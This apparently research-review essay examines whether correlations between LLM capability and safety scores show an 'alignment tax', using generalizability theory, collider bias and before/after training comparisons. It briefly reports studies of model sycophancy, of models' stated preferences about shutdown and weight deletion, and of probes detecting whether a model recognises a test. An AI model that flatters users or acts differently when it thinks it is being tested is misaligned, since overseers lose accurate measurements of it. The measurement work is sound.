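Crude scoring rules can also produce false findings. When Gringras used keywords to detect refusals, DeepSeek seemed to lose 14.2 points on borderline requests under a scaffold, but with a judge model it appeared to gain 3.6. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports a similar problem in capability tests, where rigid answer matching marks correct answers as wrong because of their form. When judge models graded the answers instead, the tested models looked much less sensitive to prompt wording.

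### Shifts and reorderings

Whether a change of setting matters for a comparison depends on whether it affects all models alike. Let $y_{i1}$ and $y_{i2}$ be the scores of model $i$ in two settings, and let $\bar D$ be the average change over all models. Each model's change then has two parts:

$$y_{i2} - y_{i1} = \bar D + (D_i - \bar D), \qquad D_i = y_{i2} - y_{i1}$$

The first part, $\bar D$, is a shift that all models share. It leaves the differences between models unchanged, so it can't change a between-model correlation or the slope of safety on capability. The second part is an interaction, which changes the differences between models and may reorder them.

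The evaluation setting can change one model's score much more than another's without changing their order. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the instructions for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same answers from six models to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, it called 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, but only 3.2% to 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text, where it is often debatable whether an answer does harm.

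All six models rank in the same order under the two versions that gave DeepSeek its lowest and highest rates, so a rank correlation between safety and capability would be the same under either version. But the gap between the safest and the least safe model is 12.8 points under one and 37.0 under the other, so the number of safety points associated with each capability point would change.

Several changes of setting can now be compared. The rank correlations are calculated from the published scores.

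| Change of setting | Test | Average change | Range over models | Rank correlation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice to open-ended | MMLU | −9.2 | −11.0 to −7.0 | not available |
| Multiple choice to open-ended | Sycophancy | +19.6 | +2.9 to +32.9 | 0.8 |
| Direct call to map-reduce | Sycophancy | +0.4 | −16.8 to +18.8 | 0.5 |
| Mildest to harshest judge wording for DeepSeek | Refusing harmful requests | −11.9 | −24.2 to 0 | 1.0 |

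Changing the format of MMLU shifts all models' scores by nearly the same amount. Map-reduce has almost no average effect on sycophancy, but its effect varies greatly from model to model, which makes the average especially misleading. These differences between models are also why the choice of scaffold can explain only 0.5% of the overall variation in the study and still have a very large effect on a particular model.

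The 0.8 for sycophancy should be treated with some caution. Gringras notes that GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one, and attributes the change to format. But Opus was also ahead on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, by 49.0% to 42.5%. The change of leader may be due more to the 70 questions used in the format experiment than to the format.

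Rewording the questions often changes scores while leaving the ranking of models mostly intact. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that many models did worse on paraphrased questions but mostly kept their places. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that the effect clearly depended on the model's strength, with weak models tending to gain from rephrasing and strong ones to lose. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that gets most answers wrong has few correct ones to lose. In the same study, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on school mathematics, but below 40% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly under every wording. That drop does not by itself show that some wordings were harder than others, because a model with an independent 93% chance of success on each of 13 wordings would get all of them right only 39% of the time.

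*AlienBench* (2026), which measures how unusual models' writing is, counts two prompt wordings as equivalent only if the rank correlation between the models' scores is at least 0.9 and the average change in score is no more than a tenth of the scale. This is sensible because the first condition detects changes in the models' ranking and the second detects large shifts in their scores. Studies of capability and safety could apply the same rule to both scores.

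A shift in scores caused by the evaluation setting is harmless only if every model is tested in the same setting. When an analyst collects developers' self-reported scores, each developer may have used its own prompts and scaffold, so the shift may no longer cancel out when models are compared. If developers with strong models also choose favourable settings for their safety tests, this will create a positive correlation between capability and safety scores.

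An alignment tax is the difference between a model's scores before and after safety training, so the evaluation setting changes the tax only if it affects the two versions differently. For example, a model might score 85 on a multiple-choice exam before safety training and 84 after it. On open-ended versions of the same questions, it might score 76 before and 70 after, because it has started refusing some of them. The tax is 1 point in one format and 6 in the other, and both figures are correct. Such a difference is plausible because a model that has to pick a letter has less opportunity to refuse. Neither Gringras nor Li and colleagues tested versions of their models without safety training, so their results can't show how much a measured tax depends on the format. Anyone who has the model from before and after safety training could find out by testing each version in both formats.

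## Dividing the variation among models, benchmarks and settings

Scores vary with the model, the benchmark, the setting and chance. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the essay question and the grader as well as the student. Evaluators of language models can use it to estimate whether differences between models would persist if the benchmark or setting changed, and to decide whether to add benchmarks, settings or reruns.

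### Six GPQA losses

The simplest data for this purpose come from a crossed design, in which every model meets every condition. Huang and colleagues used a small one when they trained three reasoning models on each of two safety datasets. The models lost these numbers of points on GPQA:

| Safety data | s1.1 | DeepSeek | LIMO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 23.24 | 15.16 | 14.64 | 17.68 |
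| SafeChain | 7.07 | 1.01 | 8.08 | 5.39 |
| Average | 15.16 | 8.09 | 11.36 | 11.53 |

Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of model $i$ with dataset $j$. It is the sum of the overall average, the model's deviation from that average, the dataset's deviation, and a remainder:

$$L_{ij} = \bar L + (\bar L_{i\cdot} - \bar L) + (\bar L_{\cdot j} - \bar L) + e_{ij}$$

For s1.1 with DirectRefusal, the parts are 11.53 + 3.62 + 6.15 + 1.94 = 23.24. The remainder $e_{ij}$ contains any random error and any interaction, where a dataset hurts one model more than the averages predict.

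The next table shows the sums of squares, calculated by squaring each kind of deviation and adding over the six losses. The dataset accounts for 75% of the total, the model for 17%, and interaction and error together for 8%.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 226.7 | 75% | 71.3 | 79% |
| Model | 50.1 | 17% | 6.1 | 7% |
| Interaction and error | 25.7 | 8% | 12.8 | 14% |

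The two right-hand columns correct for chance. Even if the three models had identical true losses, their averages would differ a little through error, so the 17% includes some noise. To remove it, divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (one for two datasets, two for three models, two for the remainder) to get a mean square. The variance component for models is then

$$\hat\sigma^2_M = \frac{MS_M - MS_e}{n_D} = \frac{25.0 - 12.8}{2} = 6.1$$

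where $n_D$ is the number of datasets. The correction cuts the models' share from 17% to 7%.

Six numbers are too few to estimate the shares precisely. The average losses with the two datasets differ by 12.3 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 24.9 if the three models are treated as a sample of reasoning models in general. All three also started from the same base model, so the model component can reflect only the effects of their different reasoning training.

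Even that small model component may be an artefact of sampling error. Each model has only one GPQA score from before safety training, and both of its losses are calculated from that score. If s1.1's score was too high by chance, both of its losses are too large, and the analysis attributes the excess to the model. Sampling error in a single GPQA score can be as large as 3.5 points, a variance of about 12, which is twice the model component.

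There are also no replicates. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that with one run per cell, the noise floor can't be computed because interaction can't be separated from error. Anand ran everything three times, but the service that passed requests to the models had stored their earlier replies and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the error at first appeared to be zero.

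Huang and colleagues also tested the s1.1 model on AIME24 and MATH500, which allows one more small decomposition. Across the three tests and two datasets, the dataset accounts for 78% of the sum of squares, the test for 7%, and their interaction and error together for 15%. The interaction is visible in MATH500, which shows the largest loss of the three tests with DirectRefusal and the smallest with SafeChain. Any claim about which capability suffers most from safety training should therefore name the dataset.

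### The coefficient G

An evaluation usually varies more than one condition. If model $i$ takes benchmark $j$ in setting $k$, its score is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + M_i + B_j + S_k + (MB)_{ij} + (MS)_{ik} + (BS)_{jk} + (MBS)_{ijk} + e_{ijk}$$

$M_i$ is how far the model's average over all benchmarks and settings lies from that of other models, and its variance $\sigma^2_M$ measures the lasting differences between models. $B_j$ and $S_k$ are the difficulties of the benchmark and the setting. The terms in brackets are interactions. For instance, $(MB)_{ij}$ is large when a model does unusually well on one benchmark.

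The generalizability coefficient G is the share of variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences. With $n_B$ benchmarks, $n_S$ settings and $n_R$ reruns of each combination, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MB}}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MBS}}{n_B n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_B n_S n_R}}$$

The difficulty terms are left out because they shift every model's score equally, which leaves the differences between models unchanged. G is 1 if a fresh set of benchmarks and settings would reproduce those differences exactly, and 0 if there are no lasting differences to reproduce. Testers conventionally ask for a G of at least 0.80.

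*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) illustrates what a low G means in practice. Three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences, and G was 0.336. Claude-3-Haiku ranked third, but leaving out one rater moved it to first and leaving out another moved it to last.

Each term in the denominator shrinks only when the evaluator increases the numbers beneath it. A decision study puts estimated components into the formula and tries out designs nobody has run. Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, works through a case in which people performed tasks and raters scored them. The variance component for people was 0.298, for the interaction of person and task 0.493, and for the interaction of person and rater zero. Everything left over came to 0.148. Five tasks with three raters each give

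$$G = \frac{0.298}{0.298 + \frac{0.493}{5} + \frac{0.148}{15}} = 0.73$$

while ten tasks with one rater each give 0.82. The second design needs ten ratings per person instead of fifteen and is more reliable, because people differed in which tasks suited them and hardly at all in which raters did. With five tasks, even an unlimited supply of raters would only bring G to 0.75.

The evaluator must also decide what larger set of conditions the tested ones represent. In the teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan calls this set the universe of admissible observations, meaning all the prompts and raters the investigator would accept as substitutes for the ones used. A company that cares only about four particular safety tests should count a model's special strength on one of them as a real difference, while someone who wants to know whether a model is safe in general should count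 it as error. The company therefore gets a higher G from the same data.

### How well a safety average ranks models

Gringras computed G for a safety average over four benchmarks and four ways of calling the model (directly and through three scaffolds). G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The calculation covers five models because the sixth had no valid sycophancy scores.

The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so models differed mostly in which safety tests they did well on and much less in their average score. This agrees with the weak correlations found elsewhere between safety tests, and it makes adding benchmarks the obvious way to raise G. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would give a G of 0.51. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the added benchmarks. If the model-by-benchmark interaction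 were the only source of error, tripling the benchmarks to twelve would by itself raise G to 0.50, and reaching 0.80 would take about 48.

These projections are only as reliable as the 0.251 estimate, which changes a lot with small decisions about the analysis. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and including all six models with a method that tolerates missing scores gives 0.37. Using the data from before exclusions gives 0.00. The intervals around these estimates all include zero and extend to at least 0.75. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a model based on such an average. That seems right, although the intervals mean the average could also be quite reliable.

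The share of variance attributed to each factor depends heavily on what the analyst counts as one observation. When Gringras analysed the 60,112 individual answers instead of averages, the benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variance, the model for 1.5%, the model-by-benchmark interaction for 1.9% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Another 77.6% was within the cells, largely because a single answer is either safe or unsafe and questions differ. Despite its small share, the scaffold changed DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score by up to 47.5 points.

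Li and colleagues divided the variance of written-answer scores for three models. "Setting" in the table combines the prompt template, the sampling and the number of worked examples. The last two columns give the setting's share of the variance divided by the model's, under two standard methods of computing sums of squares, Type II and Type III.

| Benchmark | Model | Setting | Interactions | Ratio, Type II | Ratio, Type III |
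|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| ToxiGen | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 14.9 for ToxiGen is the least reliable number here. The three models scored almost the same on that test, so the ratio's denominator, the share of variation due to the model, is close to zero, and the ratio's interval runs from 3.2 to 249.2. The two methods should agree on a complete grid like this one, so the drop to 4.3 probably comes from how the software coded the factors. Li and colleagues use the ratios only as a rough ordering.

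A high ratio also overstates how much the setting can change the models' order, because the setting's own share consists of shifts common to all three models. Only the interactions, which account for 41 to 54% of the variance, can change the order. But some of these are interactions between two features of the setting, such as template and number of examples, which also affect every model alike. The published shares don't separate these from interactions that involve the model, so they can't be used to calculate G.

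### When more questions don't help

According to the formula, adding questions or reruns does little to reduce the error when its main source is an interaction between the model and the measuring instrument. These are the usual responses to a noisy evaluation.

Anand demonstrated this with nine judge models that scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, every source of error disappears except the interaction of system and judge, so G can't exceed

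$$G_{\max} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MJ}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{MJ}$ is the variance of that interaction. For the questions in MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges.

Improving the scoring method took far fewer resources than using 25 judges. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on matched material. Having judges choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.986, but judges then favoured whichever answer came first, so each pair needs testing in both orders. The ceiling also depended on which judges Anand included, rising from 0.60 to 0.80 without three that few people would use today.

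Asking models directly can give even less consistent results than using judges. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, free time and human oversight, in five question formats with five repeats. One format was a forced choice between two outcomes, and another required a rate of exchange between them. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers the other five.

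About 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking of the outcomes from another's depended on the question format. In simulated data without any format effect, the same calculation gave more than 36.5% only 5% of the time. G was 0.348 for the full design and 0.051 for a study with one format and one repeat. Doubling the number of formats in the full design would raise G to 0.516, while doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. These couldn't just be minor variations on the same question, because two of the five existing formats gave almost identical results ($r$ = 0.99).

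G varied widely between outcomes, which the overall figure doesn't show. It was 0.894 for human oversight, the item closest to a safety test, and zero for four other outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights. A different format would therefore probably show the same preference for or against human oversight, at least in these five models.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the choice of measuring instrument can affect results enough to reverse a trend. The instrument was a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, in this case to measure how clearly the model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Building such a probe requires text that identifies the situation as a test and text that identifies it as ordinary use. Noël combined six wordings of each into 36 pairs and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

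The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and G was 0.018 for a single pair of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise G to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. There were only four models, but when Noël split the test items in half, each pair's slope was similar in both halves, with an estimated reliability of 0.87, so the wording rather than noise determined the sign. Two published studies that disagreed about this trend could therefore both have been right about their own wordings.

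Both studies give reason for caution about plotting a safety measure against model size using a single prompt. However, they measured preferences and probe scores rather than safety scores, and neither measured a relation with capability.

Noël also found that treating the 36 pairs as 36 independent wordings inflated G to 0.629, compared with 0.257 when they were analysed as six wordings crossed with six. The same error would be easy to make with a grid of settings, so an analysis of the settings tested by Li and colleagues should treat template, sampling and examples as separate sources of variation.

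### Dividing the covariance

The shares so far each describe one score, but a trade-off is a relationship between two scores. Capability and safety could each have a G of 0.9 and be positively related, negatively related or unrelated. To find out which, the analyst has to divide their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive when the two scores tend to rise together) in the same way as the variance.

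Multivariate generalizability theory does this. Suppose every model takes a capability test and a safety test in the same settings. Each source of variation then has two variances and a covariance. An invented example, in squared points:

| Source | Variance of capability | Variance of safety | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 64 | 36 | +24 | +0.50 |
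| Setting, same shift for all models | 36 | 144 | −60 | −0.83 |
| Model-by-setting interaction and error | 16 | 64 | −16 | −0.50 |

The covariance for setting is negative because some settings raise safety scores and lower capability scores for all models, as open-ended questions did in Gringras's format experiment. The covariance in the last row is negative if, for example, some prompts make a particular model refuse more, which raises its safety score but leaves it with fewer correct answers.

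An analyst who tests all the models in one shared setting gets the sum of the first and third rows. The covariance is 24 − 16 = 8, the variances are 80 and 100, and the correlation is +0.09. Averaging over 16 shared settings raises the correlation to +0.45, close to the lasting value of +0.50. An analyst who collects published scores for the same models, each from a different setting, gets the sum of all three rows. The correlation is then −0.31, and only this analyst would report a trade-off.

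The correlation of lasting model scores uses the first row alone:

$$\rho_M = \frac{\sigma_M(c,s)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_M(c)\,\sigma^2_M(s)}}$$

Here $\sigma_M(c,s)$ is the covariance of the models' lasting capability and safety scores. Estimating it takes no special software. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, analysed each score separately and then their sum, and recovered the covariance from the three variances:

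$$\sigma_M(c,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma^2_M(c+s) - \sigma^2_M(c) - \sigma^2_M(s)\right]$$

Their data were tests that 1,517 students took before and after a teaching programme. The correlation between the two tests was 0.43 for school districts, 0.69 for teachers' groups within a district and 0.59 for students within a group. Each correlation describes a different unit, so none of them is the correct correlation between the two tests. Models, developers and settings are likewise different units.

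None of the language-model studies above divides the covariance of capability and safety. The method is rarely used even in the field where it originated, according to *Applying multivariate generalizability theory to psychological assessments* (2023). But to provide the necessary data, an evaluator who already runs several models in several settings only needs to run both capability and safety tests in each setting and publish the scores separately.

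### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the observed correlation is smaller than the lasting one by a known factor:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho_M \sqrt{G_c\,G_s}$$

This is called attenuation. Suppose the safety score has a G of 0.25, as in Gringras's estimate, and the capability score has a G of 0.9, which is plausible because knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rank models similarly. The factor is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.25} \approx 0.47$. Even a perfect trade-off would then appear as a correlation of about −0.47, and a lasting correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.24. With 21 models, an observed −0.24 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.61 to +0.22.

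When the safety score is an unreliable average, a weak observed correlation is therefore poor evidence that capability and safety are unrelated. The remedy is again to add safety tests, since the capability score is already reliable. Raising $G_c$ from 0.9 to 1 would lift the ceiling on the observed correlation only from 0.47 to 0.50, but raising $G_s$ from 0.25 to 0.5 would lift it to 0.67.

Running the formula backwards to correct an observed correlation is worthwhile only when the same data yield a reasonably precise G. Dividing the correlation of −0.45 over the original panel of Wang and colleagues by 0.47 gives −0.95, a nearly perfect negative correlation. But that divisor relies on an imprecise G of 0.25 from other models and other benchmarks. With a G of 0.879, the top of Gringras's interval, the corrected value would be −0.51. With a G of 0.1 it would be −1.5, which is impossible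 for a correlation.

Attenuation also can't explain a change of sign, because on average it only shrinks a correlation toward zero. An unreliable test can make a strong trade-off look weak, but a reversal must come from sampling error, a different set of models, or correlated errors like those in the invented table.

### The reliability of a measured tax

An alignment tax is a difference between two capability scores, and differences are often much less reliable than the scores behind them. Let $x$ be the score before safety training and $y$ the score after it. Across models, the variance of the tax is

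$$\sigma^2_{x-y} = \sigma^2_x + \sigma^2_y - 2\sigma_{xy}$$

This holds separately for the lasting parts of the scores and for their errors. Suppose the lasting scores before and after training each have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.98, because strong models stay strong. Each score also has an error variance of 4, so its G is 0.96. The lasting variance of the tax is 100 + 100 − 196 = 4 and its error variance is 4 + 4 = 8, so its G is only 0.33. A ranking of developers by the size of their models' tax would mostly reflect error, even though both sets of scores are highly reliable.

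Giving both versions the same questions in the same setting makes the estimate of the tax more precise, because some of the error is then shared by both scores and cancels in the subtraction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the tax falls from 8 to 4 and G rises to 0.5. Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues use the multivariate method because simpler methods usually assume that the errors in the before and after scores are unrelated.

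G measures only how well an evaluation distinguishes between models, so a low G for the tax doesn't mean that the tax is small, uncertain or unstable. If safety training lowered every model's score by exactly 5 points, the tax would be completely stable, but its lasting variance would be zero, and so would its G. The relevant statistics for the size of a tax are the average loss, with its interval, and the standard deviation of the true losses across models.

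### Different models, different shares

Variance shares depend on which models are compared as well as on the test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a G of 0.60 for a measure of safety calibration, the lowest of all its measures. The raters agreed well enough, but nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left few differences to measure. Adding a few lower-scoring models would have raised G without any change to the test. In Anand's data, restricting the comparison to ten current frontier models cut the models' share of the variance to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four question sets.

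In a more extreme case from Noël, G for comparing families with a single pair of wordings was 0.00002 across seven models from three families. Adding a fourth family raised it to 0.640, which could pass as acceptable in a paper. But all the models in that fourth family have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the comparison of families was partly a comparison of model size, and Noël declined to report the higher figure as a reliability.

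With few models, the variance among them can't be estimated precisely, however much each one is tested. Even if every model's lasting score were known exactly, a variance estimated from five independent models would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 independent models, the interval would be about 0.68 to 1.6 times the estimate. Related models add less information than independent ones, and panels are rarely random samples, so a G from this year's panel may not hold for next year's releases.

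A share of the variation also does not identify a cause. Huang and colleagues decided which dataset each model received, so the gap between DirectRefusal and SafeChain is an effect of the training data on those three models. The 75% depends on which datasets they compared, and a third dataset resembling SafeChain would have lowered it. When the models in a panel come from different companies, no researcher has assigned their training, so even a precise and strongly negative $\rho_M$ would leave open whether safety training had reduced the capability of any of them.

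## Does a stable trade-off show that there is an alignment tax?

A negative correlation between capability and safety is a pattern in test scores, whereas an alignment tax is an effect of training. Even if the correlation held for every panel of models and every evaluation setting, inferring a tax from it would take an argument with roughly these premises:

1. Capability and safety scores are negatively related.
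2. The relation is stable.
3. No common cause, shared test content or selection of models explains it.
4. Safety training moves models along it, toward higher safety and lower capability.
5. No available method does better.

The conclusion that making models safer reduces their capability can mean that safety training, as developers now do it, lowers capability. This follows from the fourth premise alone. It can also mean that nobody can currently make a model equally safe without losing capability, which requires the fifth premise as well.

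Some writers put the second meaning into the definition. The survey of trustworthiness by Wang and colleagues defines the safety tax as fine-tuning on safety data that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". It traces the idea to image classifiers, where training against adversarial attacks reduced ordinary accuracy. Under that definition, a single method that preserved general performance would prove that the safety tax doesn't exist, whereas if the tax is a measured loss, the same method has a tax of zero.

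### A negative and stable relation

The best support for the first two premises is that sycophancy rose with capability among both chat and base models in *Safetywashing*. But scores on other safety tests in the same study correlated strongly and positively with capability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between a model's size and its resistance to attacks. Resistance fell with size in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families but rose in the Gemma family.

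Someone who believes in the alignment tax can fall back on a narrower premise, such as that more capable models are more sycophantic. That is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to a tax on training against sycophancy.

Stability is also weak evidence about causes, because any stable cause produces a stable correlation. The sycophancy correlation, for example, appears even among base models, which have had no safety training.

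### Release decisions can create a trade-off

Suppose that half of the models developers build are highly capable, half are safe, and the two properties are independent. Developers release every model except those that are neither highly capable nor safe, since nobody would want them.

| Capability | Safety | Share of models built | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25% | Yes |
| High | Low | 25% | Yes |
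| Low | High | 25% | Yes |
| Low | Low | 25% | No |

Count high as 1 and low as 0. Among the released models, each score has an average of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9, and the average product of the two is 1/3. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{9}} = -0.5$$

Outsiders would see a clear trade-off, even though safety had no effect on any model's capability. The −0.5 would also be stable as long as developers kept the same release rule. Testing more released models or changing the prompts wouldn't remove it.

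Epidemiologists call this collider bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings if either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows the other landed heads.

Real release decisions are less strict, which weakens the effect. If developers release a fraction $p$ of the models that are low on both, the correlation becomes

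$$r = -\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ it is only −0.17. Munafò and colleagues likewise found that weak selection caused little bias in most of their simulations, while strong selection could produce a false association in every run. In their real example, from a large British birth cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no association with mothers' education (odds ratio 1.01), but in a subgroup chosen because DNA samples were available, the odds ratio was 1.20 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.41).

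The direction of the bias depends on the rule for withholding models. If developers withheld only the models that were capable and unsafe, the correlation among the rest would be +0.5. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. Withholding models for capability alone narrows the range of capability scores, which tends to weaken an existing correlation but doesn't create one.

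Analysts also choose which models to include. In the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, more capable models produced more valid output on the prompt-injection test (a correlation of +0.55). An analyst who drops models with too much invalid output will therefore mostly drop weak ones.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much release decisions have distorted published correlations, because that would require scores for unreleased models. Comparing versions of the same model before and after safety training avoids most of the problem, as long as researchers report every model they trained.

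### Developers, dates and shared base models

A common cause, such as release date, could affect both scores without either affecting the other. Newer models are more capable. Suppose developers have also trained them to refuse less because customers complained. Capability and refusal scores would then be negatively correlated even if refusal training had never reduced capability.

If the analyst knows the release dates, a partial correlation can remove their straight-line influence. With $t$ for date, it is

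$$r_{cs\cdot t} = \frac{r_{cs} - r_{ct}\,r_{st}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ct}^2)(1-r_{st}^2)}}$$

Suppose that date has a correlation of +0.8 with capability and −0.6 with safety. If the observed correlation between capability and safety is −0.48, the partial correlation controlling for date is zero, so date could account for all of the observed correlation. If the observed correlation is −0.60, the partial correlation is −0.25, and this remainder could be due to date in some other way or to another cause.

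Developers differ in their data, staff and priorities, and in the same audit, the developer of a model explained more of the variation in safety than capability did. Comparing only models from the same developer removes these differences, but it can also remove part of a real tax. If one company does much more safety training than another and its models are less capable as a result, adjusting for the developer discards that loss of capability. No adjustment is right for every purpose, because the differences between developers include both the confounders and the treatment, which is safety training.

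Shared base models cause a similar problem on public leaderboards, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of a few originals. If fifty models are fine-tuned from a base that is good at mathematics and easy to jailbreak, and fifty from another that is weak at mathematics and hard to jailbreak, the hundred points will show a strong trade-off but provide little more evidence than two points would.

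In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a common cause in data on more than 1,500 leaderboard models. After controlling for it, they could explain scores on six benchmarks with three underlying abilities. They inferred that general problem-solving contributes to instruction-following, which in turn contributes to mathematics. The benchmarks didn't include a safety test, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't test for an alignment tax. Inferring causal direction from leaderboard scores also requires strong assumptions, including that scores are linear combinations of a few abilities.

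Models built on the same base can differ greatly in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports large safety gaps between the instruct and thinking versions of both Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B. Each pair shares a base, so the gaps must come from post-training, but the two versions differ in more than their safety training.

### Shared test content

A model can look safe on tests such as WMDP and AgentHarm through ignorance or incompetence, so these tests build part of a trade-off into the scores. An analyst can remove this part by choosing safety tests that a model can't pass that way.

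Leaked test questions are harder to deal with. *LeakScale* (2026) measured their effect by fine-tuning two copies of each model in the same way, except that only one copy was exposed to benchmark tasks. Across two model families and two domains, exposure to the exact tasks raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

That is as large as many reported alignment taxes. If a model has memorised some answers and safety training makes it forget them, its score could fall by several points with no loss of real ability. Nobody seems to have shown that this happens, but testing the model on newly written questions before and after safety training would rule it out.

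### Whether safety training moves models along the line

Direct evidence for the fourth premise comes from testing models before and after safety training. In the DirectRefusal experiments, which showed the most dramatic changes, models gave far fewer harmful answers after training but reasoned much worse. These results leave little doubt that some safety training lowers capability.

Measurements before and after training don't show that models follow the line that a correlation across models would suggest. A model following that line would lose capability at the rate given by its slope, but the measured rates differ too much to match a single slope. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B supervised fine-tuning on safety data, its StrongReject score rose from 44.8 to 90.5. Its GPQA score stayed at 34.2, its MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 72.0, and its IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 57.3. For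 each point gained on StrongReject, the model therefore lost 0 points on GPQA, 0.03 on MMLU and 0.15 on IFEval.

Capability training can also reduce safety, as in the invented training run on mathematics alone. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on long chains of reasoning can severely damage its safety. If safety training then restored the lost safety without reducing capability, the alignment tax would be zero.

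Ulurmak and Kurban discuss the shallow alignment hypothesis, which proposes that some post-training changes refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. If true, this would make small alignment taxes likely. They judge the evidence compatible with the hypothesis in selected models, but not enough to show that post-training only ever changes style. The DirectRefusal losses are a good reason for that caution.

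A supporter of the argument could correctly reply that any loss caused by safety training is a tax, whatever the exact slope. But this makes the correlation unnecessary, because the before-and-after comparison would establish the tax even if capability and safety were unrelated or positively related across models.

### A real tax behind a positive correlation

Biologists' standard explanation for why a trade-off can go unseen is the Y-model, in which an organism acquires resources and then divides them between two uses. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* applies it to insects that spend energy on flight and on eggs. If insects differ mostly in how they divide their energy, the two traits are negatively correlated. If they differ mostly in how much energy they have, the correlation is positive, although each insect still gives up eggs to fly. This happens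 in fig trees, where the trade-off between producing seeds and wasps appears only after accounting for differences in resources between figs.

AI developers also differ in resources. Let $R_i$ be the effect of developer $i$'s general resources on both scores, and $D_i$ the safety points it adds through safety training, at a cost of $k$ capability points each:

$$C_i = R_i - kD_i, \qquad S_i = R_i + D_i$$

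If resources and safety training vary independently, the covariance of the two scores is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(C,S) = \operatorname{Var}(R) - k\operatorname{Var}(D)$$

Suppose that $k = 0.3$ and that $R$ and $D$ each have a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is +0.47, even though every developer loses 0.3 capability points for each safety point it adds. If the developers' resources are more similar, so that $R$ has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation falls to −0.26, although the tax is the same.

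The problem is common in biology. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis which found that studies of individual organisms often detect little or no trade-off where theory predicts one. It also cites another that found positive genetic correlations between survival and other traits. Hidden differences in resources are one possible reason, but a missing correlation doesn't prove that a hidden trade-off exists. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments can reveal such trade-offs unequivocally.

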